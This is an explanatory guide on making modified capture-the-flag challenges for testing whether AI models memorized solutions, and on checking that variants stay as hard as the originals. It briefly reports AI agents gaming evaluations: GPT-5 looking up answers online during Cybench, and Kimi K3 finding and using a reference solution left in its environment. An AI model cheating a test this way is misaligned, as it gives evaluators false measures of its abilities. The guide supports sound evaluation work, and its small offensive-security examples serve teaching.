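# Checking that a modified security challenge is as hard as the original

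## Why a modified challenge must be as hard as the original

A capture-the-flag challenge is a security exercise built around a weakness that its author planted or knew about. The solver gets some files, or the address of a running server, and exploits the weakness to recover a secret string, the flag, which proves that the solver succeeded. Human teams compete all year round, and *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) counted 192 online competitions in the first eight months of 2025. Because a computer can check the flag, the same challenges are a convenient test of how well AI models can hack.

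An AI model attempts a challenge as an agent, meaning that software connects the model to tools, usually a command line on an isolated machine. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 40 challenges from professional-level competitions, describes the process. The model chooses a command, the machine runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to choose the next command. This repeats until the agent submits a flag or uses up its budget of steps, money or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The usual score is the solve rate, the share of attempts that recover the flag.

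### How solutions get into training data

After a competition, players post write-ups, which are step-by-step accounts of how they solved a challenge, often with the working script and the flag. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US agency NIST, noted in November 2025 that many Cybench challenges have write-ups. These are public online, and developers train models on text from the open web, so a model may have been trained on the solution to a challenge before anyone tests it.

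Some teams deliberately train models on write-ups. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gathered 6,188 of them, covering 4,610 challenges from 543 competitions, and left out every competition that supplied its test benchmarks. One model then played the contestant while another, which could see the write-up, imitated the machine, and the transcripts became training data. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) similarly used 8,361 write-ups as hints for agents whose runs became training data. The field has no standard protocol for keeping test challenges out of training data, and *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) calls for one. Outside evaluators of a commercial model usually cannot see its training data.

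Memorization here means solving a challenge with the help of a solution, flag or write-up seen in training. It does not include looking up the answer during the test, which CAISI caught GPT-5 doing three times on Cybench. An evaluator can prevent look-ups by cutting off internet access, but has no comparable way to remove what a model has already learned.

Reading an agent's transcript is of limited help in telling whether it solved the challenge or remembered the solution. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, examined runs by six models on 240 challenges and found evidence of a real exploit behind only 62–87% of recovered flags, depending on the benchmark. Human reviewers checked the 127 flags that first appeared in a model's own reasoning and attributed nine to recall. But a model that remembers the method, writes out the published script and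 runs it leaves much the same transcript as one that worked the method out.

Another option is to compare old challenges with new ones. Lee and colleagues found that agents solved 14.4% of a benchmark of reused challenges and 6.3% of challenges in live competitions. But the two sets contained different challenges, and the researchers say they could not cleanly separate the effects of contamination and difficulty.

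This is why changing the challenge itself is appealing. A perturbation is a deliberate change meant to prevent success by recall while keeping the task the same, and the resulting challenge is called a variant. Comparing a variant with its own original should remove most of the difference in difficulty, but the evaluator has to check how much it actually removes.

### A small example

Dynastic is an easy cryptography challenge from Hack The Box's Cyber Apocalypse 2024 competition and is also part of Cybench. The solver gets a short Python script and the text it produced from a secret message. A write-up on CTFtime, a site that tracks competitions, includes the description, both files, a solving script and the flag.

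The script moves each letter forward in the alphabet by its position in the message, counting from zero and wrapping from Z to A. Underscores and punctuation stay the same but still count as positions. The solver moves each letter back by its position and puts the result in the competition's flag format.

Now suppose that an evaluator makes a variant. The functions get new names, a different secret message replaces the old one, and the shift starts at 7 instead of 0. The original description mentions a picture of a Roman emperor, a nudge towards the Caesar cipher (which moves every letter by the same amount). The evaluator writes a new story without the emperor. The first seven characters of each version then look like this:

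| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: message | D | I | D | _ | Y | O | U |
| Original: shift | 0 | 1 | 2 | – | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Original: output | D | J | F | _ | C | T | A |
| Variant: message | T | H | E | _ | K | E | Y |
| Variant: shift | 7 | 8 | 9 | – | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Variant: output | A | P | N | _ | V | Q | L |

A model that has memorized only the old flag will submit it and fail. A model that has memorized the published script and runs it unchanged will get `AOL_RLF`, which looks like gibberish. But every letter is off by exactly 7, so a capable agent may well notice that the output is a Caesar cipher and decode it. The modification therefore only partly prevents a model from succeeding by recalling the method.

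The variant looks close to the original in difficulty. The solver has to read one more number out of the script, and the variant no longer refers to the emperor. The write-up also links to a web page that decodes this kind of cipher automatically, which would work on the original but leave a further step on the variant. Whether these differences matter depends on who is solving the challenge and with what tools.

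### What a fall in solve rate contains

When a model solves the original challenge but fails the variant, the usual inference is that it had memorized the original. By the same reasoning, if a model's success rate over repeated attempts drops from 70% on the original to 50% on the variant, memorization accounts for the 20 percentage points.

That conclusion needs the variant to be exactly as hard as the original, and it needs luck to play no part. In general,

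**observed fall = lost recall + added difficulty + chance**

Lost recall is how much memory helped the model on the original minus how much it still helps on the variant. Added difficulty is how much the same model's score would drop from the original to the variant if it had never seen the challenge or its solution, and it is negative when the variant is easier. Chance is the part of the measured drop that would change if the evaluator ran the whole test again.

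Leave chance aside for a moment and take the fall from 70% to 50%:

| Variant compared with the original | Added difficulty | Lost recall |
|---|---|---|
| Harder by 15 points | 15 | 5 |
| Equally hard | 0 | 20 |
| Easier by 10 points | −10 | 30 |

An evaluator who sees only the solve rates on the original and the variant cannot tell whether the model memorized a little or a lot. If memorization adds 20 points on the original and nothing on the variant, but the variant is 20 points easier, a model that scores 70% on the original also scores 70% on the variant, and the memorization goes unnoticed. Missing memorization in this way is probably the more dangerous mistake, because few people look for faults in a reassuring result. In mathematics, *RePro (2026)* reports that some models improved on certain rewritten problems, so it is plausible that a rewrite could make a task easier.

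When runs are few, chance alone can produce a noticeable gap between the two versions. If a model's true solve rate is 60% on both and it attempts each ten times, it will solve the variant at least two fewer times than the original about one time in four. A result of seven solves against five is therefore weak evidence that the true solve rates differ.

In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested agents on reverse engineering, in which the solver works out what a compiled program does. They renamed challenges or paraphrased their descriptions, assuming that neither change affected difficulty. On university-level challenges from NYU-CTF, GPT-5's score fell by 30 points after renaming and 25 after paraphrasing, while Claude Opus 4.7's fell by 7.7 points after each. On picoCTF, a set for high-school students, no model's score fell by more than 5 points. The researchers concluded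 that agents rely on surface cues but that most solves survive the changes, so agents use both memorization and real analysis.

The design makes the falls hard to interpret. Each model had one attempt per challenge, and the researchers reran only the challenges it had solved. The starting figure was therefore 100% by construction, and chance could only lower the second figure. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each challenge in a set, and the ones it solved on a single attempt are rerun unchanged, its expected solve rate on the rerun is 80%, a fall of 20 points with no perturbation.

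The difference between the two benchmarks is also better explained by luck than by memorization. The drops were smaller on picoCTF, where models could recite some flags without seeing the files, and larger on NYU-CTF, where they recalled almost none. Memorization would suggest the opposite, whereas harder challenges that a model solves only some of the time would produce roughly this pattern. Rerunning the unchanged originals would have helped to distinguish the two explanations, and Benkraouda and colleagues name repeated sampling as a next step. Models may still have relied on recall for the modified challenges they solved, because the program files, and so presumably the flags, stayed the same.

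### What "as hard" means

Difficulty equivalence means that, for a stated group of solvers, the original and the variant differ in difficulty by less than a margin fixed in advance. This equivalence margin is the largest difference the evaluator will treat as negligible. For example, a margin of 15 points is too wide for an evaluator who wants to detect 10 points of memorization.

Whether a variant is as hard as the original depends partly on the solvers' tools and budget. Dynastic and its variant are probably about equally hard for an agent that can write and run Python, because each needs only a script of a few lines. A model without tools has to do the alphabet arithmetic letter by letter, and larger shifts may cause more errors. A beginner who relies on the emperor and the web decoder might find the variant much harder.

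Solvability and identical program behaviour are both weaker than difficulty equivalence, but are easily mistaken for it. A modified challenge is solvable if some procedure still recovers the flag, and its behaviour is identical if the changed code does exactly what the old code did. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) produced variants with both properties, and the results show how little these properties guarantee about difficulty. Their tool, Evolve-CTF, rewrites Python challenges without altering what the programs do, and uses each challenge's known solution to confirm that the variant remains solvable. They applied it to 16 challenges, including Dynastic, and ran 13 model configurations five times on every version, for a total of 1,040 attempts for each kind of change.

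| Change to the code | Solve rate |
|---|---|
| None (original) | 98.0% |
| New names for variables, functions and classes | 97.3% |
| Redundant loops, conditionals, functions and comments together | 64.0% |
| The same insertions plus new names | 55.7% |
| An obfuscation tool that also encrypts text and compresses the code | 28.4% |
| Redundant conditionals, then the obfuscation tool | 22.9% |

Honarvar and colleagues attribute the fall in solve rate from 98.0% to 55.7% to the extra work the agents had to do. Across all models, the redundant insertions nearly doubled the number of tool calls, from 4,440 to 8,776. Of all failures in the experiment, 97.9% came from hitting the limit of 200,000 tokens, and only 1.1% from submitting wrong flags. Someone who knew only that the program behaved identically and that the known solution still worked might mistake the fall for evidence of massive memorization.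 Lost recall may account for some of the 42-point drop, but we can't determine how much from the solve rates alone.

A claim that two versions are equally hard is also incomplete unless it states the token budget. In one failed run on an obfuscated challenge, a syntax error in its decompression script led the agent through several dead ends. It eventually wrote a correct script, but by then it had used too much of its budget to finish. With a larger budget, that run might have succeeded. Two versions can differ greatly in difficulty at 200,000 tokens and only slightly at two million.

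A modified challenge can behave differently from the original and still be as hard. The Dynastic variant uses a different shift and prints different output, but it may still be as hard as the original for the agents in question. A rule that allowed only behaviour-preserving edits would exclude this variant. It would also exclude changing the flag, which is the simplest way to stop an agent from succeeding with a memorized one.

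An evaluator can take the checks roughly in order of cost:

1. Write down, before changing anything, what has to stay the same.
2. Run reference solutions (scripts or written procedures that solve a challenge as its author intended) on both versions.
3. Search both versions for unintended solutions, which reach the flag without using the weakness that the challenge was built around, and for hints that the edit added or removed.
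4. Time human solvers on each version.
5. Run models whose exposure to the original is known, above all unexposed models, which have seen neither the original nor its solutions.
6. Decide statistically whether the remaining difference in difficulty lies inside the margin, and only then interpret the fall in solve rate.

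## Stating what must stay the same before changing anything

The evaluator should write down what "equally hard" means, including the allowed margin, before editing anything. An evaluator who decides this only after seeing the results can make almost any pair of challenges pass. If the variant turns out to be 12 points harder, for example, a margin of 15 points will look reasonable. With a written definition, whoever makes the variant also knows what must stay the same.

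### Writing the claim

For Dynastic and its variant, the claim could be:

> The solve rates on the variant and the original differ by less than 10 percentage points for AI agents that have seen neither version nor a solution to either. This applies to agents that have a command line and Python but no internet access, and are allowed 200,000 tokens and three flag submissions per attempt.

The claim that the two versions are equally hard needs to cover only agents that have seen neither. If it also covered models that had memorized the original, a drop in their solve rate on the variant would count as evidence that the variant was harder, and the evaluator could never detect memorization.

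The solvers also need to be at a skill level where a difference could show up. An agent that always solves both versions, or never solves either, will make them look equally hard even if they aren't. Of the 16 challenges that Honarvar and colleagues modified, three were so simple that nearly all the models solved every version. Those results don't show whether the changes would make the challenges harder for a weaker model. It would be better to specify models that solve, for example, between 20% and 80% of comparable challenges.

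The claim names the tools and the budget because either can favour the original. For example, the web decoder would favour the original Dynastic challenge if agents had internet access. Honarvar and colleagues set their token limit well above what models typically needed for the unmodified challenges, and agents still ran out on many of the modified ones. If the evaluator expects the variant to take more steps, the claim should cover more than one budget. It should also fix the number of submissions, since each extra one gives the agent another chance to guess.

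Then comes the list of features to hold fixed. For Dynastic it might be:

- The weakness: the cipher has no secret key, so anyone with the script can reverse it.
- The steps: read the script, work out the shift at each position, undo it, and add the flag format.
- The materials: one short script, its output, and a description that hints at the Caesar cipher.
- The amount of code and how easy it is to read.
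- The length of the secret message and the kinds of characters in it.

The variant departs from this list because its new story leaves out the Roman emperor, who was a hint to the cipher. An evaluator working from the list would have written a different hint or recorded the missing one as a known difference.

A challenge with a running server needs a longer list. *Introducing SOLVE*, a guide to scoring difficulty from Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, gives some examples. The same vulnerable service is harder to exploit fully if it runs under an account with few privileges, because the solver then has to gain more privileges afterwards. It may also be harder if the solver can't read the source code, or if the program has a stack canary, a value in memory that reveals when an attacker has overwritten what lies next to it. Someone who rebuilds an old challenge on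 a newer system could add a canary without noticing, by using the compiler's default settings.

### Which changes are riskiest

The table lists seven common perturbations, starting with those least likely to alter the difficulty.

| Change | What could make the variant harder | What could make it easier |
|---|---|---|
| New flag | The flag is longer, or the checking program mishandles one of its characters | The flag is easy to guess |
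| New title | The old title hinted at the method | The new title gives the method away |
| Paraphrased description | A hint or a necessary detail disappears | The new wording spells out something the solver had to work out |
| Renamed identifiers (names of variables, functions and classes) | Meaningful names become meaningless | The new names explain the code better |
| Redrawn parameters (keys, sizes, starting values) | Larger values need more computation or more care | A special value turns the protection off |
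| Inserted or obfuscated code | There is more to read, or a layer of disguise to remove | Added comments or output explain the program |
| Same weakness rebuilt in a new program | The program has an unfamiliar library, extra protections or more files to search | The program is smaller, or has a new unintended solution |

The order is a judgement and may not hold for every challenge. For example, paraphrasing is riskier than renaming if the description contains something the solver needs. Changes can also interact. In the experiment by Honarvar and colleagues, renaming alone barely lowered scores, but adding it to inserted code lowered them by about 8 points more than the inserted code did alone.

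Even renaming can make a challenge harder or easier. Dynastic's script has a function called `encrypt` and two helpers, `to_identity_map` and `from_identity_map`, which convert letters to numbers and back. Replacing `encrypt` with a random string removes a clue, while renaming `from_identity_map` to `number_to_letter` adds one. The safest approach is probably to replace each name with one about as informative.

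### What went wrong in picoCTF

In 2014, the organizers of picoCTF, a competition for school students, gave teams different versions of some challenges to catch those that copied flags. *Automatic Problem Generation for Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (Burket, Chapman and colleagues, 2015) describes two ways to do this. Organizers can use the same challenge with a different flag for each team, which keeps the difficulty consistent. They can also change the details that a team needs to solve the challenge, but then some teams may get an easier version.

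In a challenge called ZOR, one randomly generated version was much easier than the rest. The program encrypted a message by combining every byte with the same secret byte, the key, using an operation called XOR. The organizers generated 100 versions, each with a key drawn at random from 256 possible values. On almost all of them, teams submitted about ten wrong flags for every correct one, but on one version, correct flags outnumbered wrong ones by more than two to one. That version's key was 0, and XOR with 0 changes nothing, so the message stayed in plain text, with the flag in it.

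New flags also caused trouble. In the challenge Internet Inspection, the program that checked submissions was meant to remove stray formatting, but it also cut off any final "t" or "d". Teams whose flag ended in either letter could solve the challenge and still have their answer rejected. This affected about one version in thirteen. The organizers had solved several versions by hand before the competition without hitting the fault, but someone who tests five random versions will miss a fault this common about two times in three.

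These two faults would skew the results of a memorization test in opposite directions. With a key of 0, a model that had only memorized the original could read the new flag directly, and the evaluator would not notice the memorization. With the faulty checker, a model that had legitimately solved the variant would appear to have failed, and the evaluator might conclude that it had relied on memory of the original.

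The remedy for special values is to exclude them before drawing. *Automatic Challenge Generation for Teaching Computer Security* (Ladeira and Obelheiro, 2019) restricts the key of its Caesar cipher to 1–25, so that every version is encrypted. Dynastic needs a similar rule. Because the alphabet wraps round, a starting shift of 26 gives the same output as a starting shift of 0, so the published script would solve the variant unchanged.

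### A warning from mathematics

Parameters can shift the difficulty even when every value is valid. The best-known example is a 2024 study of school mathematics, which tested models that are weak by today's standards. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) turned 100 word problems from the test set GSM8K into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times and ran 25 models on the results. Most models scored lower than on the original questions, and the researchers suggested that some of those questions might have been in the training data.

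The published example is about a child's toys. The original question has 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 rings, and a tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62, so the tube must hold 14 balls. The template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the number of balls from 85 to 200. It can therefore never produce the original question, and all its questions have a larger total and a larger answer than the original.

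Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) estimated how much this could matter. They had two small models add numbers of different lengths and used the error rates to predict how often each model would get all three calculations in the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the prediction was 86.6% with smaller ranges that included the original values and 82.1% with the template's ranges. Larger numbers alone could therefore lower that model's accuracy by 4.5 points, compared with an observed drop of 5.9 points on the whole benchmark. For Llama3-8B, the predicted drop was only 0.8 points, so the same change can affect one solver much more than another.

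The estimate comes from a single template, so it doesn't show that arithmetic explains most of the drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that their ranges were generally close to the originals, with somewhat more three-digit answers. They also checked the calculations that another model, Gemma2-9b-it, wrote out in its answers. Of these, 98.9% were right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new questions, while the model's score fell from 87.0% to 79.1%. If a question takes four calculations and any error makes the answer wrong, the difference in calculation accuracy would account for about 2 of the 8 points lost.

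Ivanova and colleagues also raise some doubt about how many models really got worse. They compared each model's two scores and found no statistically significant difference for 21 of the 25. Three models did significantly worse on the new questions and one did significantly better. Mirzadeh and colleagues had found significant differences for most models, but their test treated the score on the 100 original questions as exact, even though chance affects that score too. When Ivanova and colleagues pooled models from different families, they found weak evidence of an overall decline, which larger numbers in the new questions, memorization of the originals, or both could explain.

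Drawing new values from a range centred on the original, and excluding the original itself, would have avoided much of this argument. In cryptography challenges, the choice of value can matter by much more than a few points. Many depend on factoring a large number into two primes, and doubling its number of digits can turn minutes of computation into days.

### Inserted code and rebuilt programs

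Inserting code makes it almost impossible to keep the amount of reading the same. Evolve-CTF, a tool built by Honarvar and colleagues, adds loops that never run, but their conditions are so complicated that the solver has to analyse them carefully to confirm this. It sometimes reuses variable names from the original program inside the loops, which makes the dead code look relevant. These additions help test whether an agent copes with clutter, but they are a poor choice for a memorization test because they are meant to create extra work. Obfuscation can add even more work, since the solver may have to recover readable code before starting on the challenge.

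Rebuilding the weakness in a new program makes success by recall much less likely, because little of the published script will still work. The new program also need not contain any clutter. But nearly every feature on the evaluator's list can change at once. Burket and colleagues built prototype challenges that varied in this deeper way but left them out of the 2014 competition because they could not easily ensure that the versions were similarly difficult.

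They expected the approach to work better for beginners' challenges than for advanced ones. In a beginners' challenge, the player often knows which attack to use and the hard part is carrying it out. An advanced challenge may be hard because the player has to spot an unusual twist, which won't surprise someone who has seen it before. This matters less to an evaluator than to someone writing practice exercises, because a model that has seen neither version meets the twist for the first time in whichever one it is given. The evaluator still has to hide the twist equally well in both versions.

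Ladeira and Obelheiro's experiment shows that individual challenges can differ in difficulty even when they use the same techniques. They ran two contests with 30 students. In the second, 14 students repeated the first contest's challenges, and 16 got new challenges that combined the same techniques differently. The two groups' total scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.54), but more than half of all the students got full marks, so a difference would have been hard to detect.

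The groups did differ on individual challenges. All 14 students in the first group decrypted a Caesar cipher hidden in a comment on a web page, but only 10 of the 16 in the other group solved one hidden in a file called robots.txt. Practice explains some of this gap, because the first group had seen its challenge before. The cipher was the same, but Ladeira and Obelheiro also point out that the robots.txt challenge came as a set of files, so students had to find the right file before they could start decrypting.

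### Scoring both versions with SOLVE

So far the evaluator has only a list of features and an opinion about whether they have changed. SOLVE is a way of making that opinion more systematic. Irregular introduced it in early 2025 and used it in evaluating Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A rater who knows the challenge and its solution gives it a score from 0 to 10 on each of four components:

- **Code analysis:** how readable, complex and long the code is, and how much of it an attacker can reach.
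- **Vulnerability discovery:** how complicated the weakness is, how many types of bug it involves, and whether it sits in one function or depends on several programs interacting.
- **Exploit development:** how hard the main logic of the attack is, how many techniques it needs, and how much work it takes to deliver the attack to the target.
- **Expert knowledge:** how much specialist knowledge the solver needs, for example in cryptography.

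A formula then combines the four scores into a total. It is a version of the "smooth maximum", which means that the total stays close to the highest component and the others add a little. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* (2026), a short preview of an extension to whole hacking operations, describes the method of combining scores as the same in both systems. Irregular's full article on SOLVE+ gives the formula, which for four components *c*₁ to *c*₄ is

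**total = ln(e^*c*₁ + e^*c*₂ + e^*c*₃ + e^*c*₄ − 3)**

where ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. Subtracting 3 ensures that components with a score of 0 add nothing.

This is a sensible way to rank challenges, but it makes the total a poor guide to whether two versions match. Suppose a challenge scores 2 for code analysis, 3 for vulnerability discovery, 6 for exploit development and 2 for expert knowledge. Its total is 6.1. An edit that raises code analysis from 2 to 4 makes the code much harder to read but raises the total only to 6.2. Changes can also cancel out. If code analysis rose from 2 to 6 and exploit development fell from 6 to 2, the total would stay the same. Raters should therefore compare the versions component by component, and preferably by the narrower questions within each component.

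Raters should also score the versions without knowing which is the original. A rater who knows may hunt for faults in the variant, and one who made the variant may prefer not to find any. The evaluator can remove the title and the competition's name, supply the matching solution with each version, and ask afterwards whether the rater recognized either version. Irregular acknowledges that different experts may give the same challenge different scores, so it's better for each rater to score both versions than just one. Half the raters should start with the original and half with the variant, because whoever has studied one will find the other easier to follow.

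#### How far to trust the scores

Irregular tested SOLVE on 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian competition in which 1,424 teams solved at least one challenge. It compared the total SOLVE scores with three other measures of difficulty using R², the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with another accounts for. R² was about 0.83 for the number of teams that solved each challenge and 0.72 for the first solve time, both on logarithmic scales, and 0.79 for the difficulty level that the challenge authors had stated. These are good results, because the number of solving teams and the first solve time had an R² of only 0.88 with each other.

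However, the 16 challenges ranged from beginner level to one that no team solved. Telling such different challenges apart is far easier than detecting a small difference between an original and its variant. Suppose the number of solving teams typically varies by a factor of ten from the average (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). With an R² of 0.83, the typical prediction error is still a factor of about 2.6, so a challenge predicted to have 100 solving teams could easily have 40 or 250.

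The error may be smaller in a comparison of two versions of the same challenge. If SOLVE scores a certain kind of cryptography too low, it will probably do so in both versions, and the errors will cancel out. But the 16 challenges included no such pairs, so the test doesn't show how well SOLVE detects small differences.

Irregular found that the readability question, which covers how much obfuscation the solver has to undo, had too little effect on the code analysis score. An evaluator who relied on the component scores could therefore conclude that an obfuscated variant was only slightly harder than the original, even though Honarvar and colleagues found that solve rates fell steeply. For obfuscated variants, the raters' answers to the readability question are more informative than the component scores.

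This version of SOLVE covers only challenges in which the solver can read the code and has to find and exploit a weakness. It doesn't properly cover reverse engineering. In its own test, Irregular had to give reverse-engineering challenges a zero for vulnerability discovery, which sometimes produced odd scores. Irregular is also unsure whether the same things are difficult for people and for AI models.

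#### Dynastic and its variant

These ratings for the two versions of Dynastic are illustrative, and another rater might well choose different numbers:

| Component | Original | Variant | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code analysis | 1 | 1 | The script is equally short, with one extra number to notice |
| Vulnerability discovery | 1 | 1.5 | The variant's description no longer points to the Caesar cipher |
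| Exploit development | 1 | 1 | Both need a few lines of Python to reverse the shifts |
| Expert knowledge | 1 | 1 | Both need only a basic idea of how a substitution cipher works |
| Total | 2.1 | 2.3 | |

Both totals are well inside Irregular's "easy" band, which runs from 0 to 3.9, so someone who looked only at them would probably approve the variant. The components show where the half-point difference came from. The evaluator can easily fix it by giving the new story a general who sends coded letters to Rome, then having the raters score it again.

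## Running reference solutions on both versions

Running a reference solution on both versions of a challenge guards against one of them not working, which raters comparing the two may not notice. If an edit has made the variant impossible, every model will score zero on it, and the evaluator may conclude that the models had all memorized the original. The changes needed to make the solution work on the variant also show what a solver has to do differently, but they are a poor guide to how much harder the variant is.

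### Start with the original

The original challenge may itself be broken. Lee and colleagues reviewed 210 challenges in the NYU-CTF benchmark and flagged 26 as needing attention. Nine of these lacked the files for building their servers, and five had lost essential material that nobody could restore. They got 11 of the 26 running again. Zhuo and colleagues dropped nine challenges from InterCode-CTF, a benchmark built from picoCTF challenges, mostly because those challenges relied on picoCTF servers that had shut down.

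A challenge can also stop working after someone has checked it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Configuration Validation*, a guide to building hacking evaluations, describes how a change in Kali Linux, an operating system with built-in security tools, made many evaluations impossible to solve. The evaluator should therefore run the solutions again just before testing any models.

If the original challenge is broken but the variant works, models that rely on skill will do better on the variant. That gain can cancel out the drop in scores that occurs when models can no longer recall a solution.

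### The procedure

1. Find or write a script that solves the original as its author intended and prints the flag.
2. Run it on the original in the environment that the agents will use, and pass its answer to the program that will score them.
3. Run the same script, unchanged, on the variant.
4. If it fails, make the smallest changes that recover the new flag, and record each change and the reason for it.
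5. Run each version's solution at least 20 times, restarting the challenge each time.
6. Compare the steps, the running time and the success rate.

Much of this is easy to automate. Zhang and colleagues gave each Cybench challenge a script that prints the flag as its last line. One program compares that line with the correct flag, and another checks that any server the challenge needs is reachable. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Cyber* (2025), a toolkit for hacking evaluations, includes a function that runs a solution script and sends the result through the normal scoring process. This also tests the scorer, which can have bugs. For example, picoCTF's checker cut the last letter off some flags.

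For Dynastic, the line of the script that recovers each letter needs one change, where `ch` is the encrypted letter and `i` is its position:

```
original:  chr((ord(ch) - 65 - i) % 26 + 65)
variant:   chr((ord(ch) - 65 - i - 7) % 26 + 65)
```

The modified challenge's solution has the same steps as the original's, and both scripts finish almost instantly and work every time. The evaluator should keep both scripts out of the agents' environment. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) deliberately leaves reference solutions where agents can find them, and in one run the model Kimi K3 found one and decided to use it.

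Repeated runs matter more for attacks that depend on luck, such as guessing a memory address or winning a race between two processes. An exploit that works 80% of the time has about a one in ten chance of passing ten runs in a row. Even after 20 successes in 20 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

If the reference exploit works 95% of the time on the original and 50% on the variant, the variant is probably harder, because an agent whose correct exploit fails the first time may decide the idea was wrong and try something else. The evaluator should therefore record the success rate, not just whether the exploit ever worked. *BountyBench* (2025), a benchmark for attacking and repairing real software, runs its system health checks three times and keeps the best result. That is reasonable for checking whether a server works, but an exploit that succeeds half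 the time would pass such a test 88% of the time.

Running time matters most when it is close to a time limit. In some of Cybench's published transcripts, commands timed out after 120 seconds. If a script takes 90 seconds on the original and 150 on the variant, an agent under that limit can run it in a single command on the original, but on the variant it must split up the work or run the script in the background.

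### What the changes to the solution can tell the evaluator

A solution that works on both versions with few or no changes does not necessarily show that they are about equally hard. The best evidence on this comes from a study of real software. *CrossPloit* (Nguyen-Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) took working exploits for known weaknesses in Python web software and tried them on older releases. Of the 149 releases confirmed to be vulnerable, the unchanged exploit worked on only 22. For the other 127, the study sorted the necessary changes into five kinds and then tested whether AI agents could make them, using nine models in two agent programs, for a total of 18 configurations.

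| Change to the exploit | Cases | Best solve rate of any configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration files or settings | 17 | 88.2% |
| Imported modules, functions or entry points | 58 | 84.5% |
| Runtime environment, such as the Python version or database | 22 | 54.5% |
| Payload (the data the exploit sends) | 41 | 46.3% |
| Route to the weakness | 29 | 37.9% |

The ranking is rough because the categories overlap, since one case can need several kinds of change, and because each configuration had only one attempt per case. It still suggests that the size of a change is a poor guide to difficulty. A new payload may differ from the old one only in its length or encoding, yet every configuration solved fewer than half of the cases that needed one. A solver has to find out which line to change, which the person adapting a reference solution usually already knows.

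One of the weaknesses is in Django, a framework for building websites. A routine that turns web addresses into links becomes extremely slow on certain inputs, which lets an attacker tie up a server. The published exploit sends a web address followed by 100,000 copies of a semicolon and a full stop. Django 4.0 handles that in 0.006 seconds because it lacks the code that those characters trigger, but the same routine takes 7.26 seconds to process 100,000 opening brackets. If a reference solution needs this kind of change to its input, the evaluator should probably treat the variant as a new challenge, even though the weakness is in the same place.

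The experiment also gives some evidence of how much a remembered solution helps on a variant, because the agents had the original exploit in front of them, much like a model that remembers a published solution perfectly. When Nguyen-Huu and colleagues withheld the exploit and the description of its environment from one configuration, its solve rate fell from 50.4% to 15.0%. The missing description may account for some of that drop, but an old solution can evidently be very useful even when it no longer works unchanged. An evaluator who finds that the published script fails on the variant therefore can't conclude that remembering it gives a model no advantage.

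### Negative tests

So far, the evaluator has checked that the right solution succeeds. It is just as important to check that the wrong ones fail. These are the results to expect:

| Test | Original | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Run the solution written for that version | Flag accepted | Flag accepted |
| Submit the old flag | Accepted | Rejected |
| Submit the new flag | Rejected | Accepted |
| Remove the weakness and run the solution | No flag | No flag |
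| Remove the weakness and use the program normally | Works | Works |

If the variant accepts the old flag, a model can pass by reciting it. This can easily happen if the evaluator changes the flag in the challenge files but not in the scorer's settings. The reference solution would then fail too, so the two tests together would locate the fault.

Running the solution after removing the weakness shows whether the solution depends on it. Without this test, a script that recovers the flag from a leftover file could appear to confirm that the variant works as intended. When Nguyen-Huu and colleagues applied the official repair to Django 4.0, their new payload no longer caused a severe slowdown, which confirmed that it exploited the same weakness. *CyberBinGym* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on compiled programs, also scores inputs this way, counting one only if it causes the expected failure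 in the vulnerable version and no failure in the repaired one.

A failed exploit is not enough, however, because an exploit can also fail when the program no longer works. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) therefore also describes checking that normal inputs work in both the vulnerable and the repaired versions. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that, on average, 83.1% of the repairs that AI agents wrote stopped the original attack, but the agents passed the full set of security and behaviour checks on only 45.3% of tasks. An evaluator who writes a repair should test it with ordinary requests and at least one differently constructed attack. If an official repair exists, it is usually a safer choice.

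In Dynastic, removing the weakness means giving each letter its own random, secret shift. The reference solution should then print gibberish, while anyone with the list of shifts can still recover the message. Keeping only the starting shift secret would not be enough, since a solver could try all 26.

These tests cover only the solutions the evaluator thought of. The variant may still have an unintended solution, which would take a separate search to find.

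### A solver who has not seen the solution

A reference solution can work even when the challenge is missing something solvers need. Suppose the evaluator encrypts the new Dynastic message with a starting shift of 7 but accidentally gives solvers a script that uses 9. The reference solution contains the number 7 and reads only the encrypted message, so it still recovers the flag. Solvers who follow the script will get every letter wrong by two places. A good solver would probably notice the pattern, but with stronger encryption the same mistake could make the flag impossible to recover.

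Some of these mistakes are avoidable. The UK AI Security Institute advises against using privileged knowledge in solution scripts, so the script for Dynastic should read the starting shift from the supplied file. The evaluator can also encrypt a test message with that file and check that the solution recovers the message. But whoever built the variant may not notice everything they know that the solver doesn't.

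Someone who has not seen the solution should therefore solve the variant. *Quality Assurance*, a guide from METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, recommends a tester who is fairly skilled in the field, did not write the task, and knows nothing about it beyond the instructions. The tester should work with the same files, software and restrictions as the agent, and record their progress about every half hour and at each milestone. METR also recommends submitting a wrong answer, a partly correct one and the best available one to check that each gets the right score.

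METR encourages testers to use AI tools, but for a memorization test the tester should work without them. An AI assistant might have memorized the original challenge, which would make a faulty variant look solvable. The tester should also be new to the original, because someone who knows it may fill in a missing hint without noticing.

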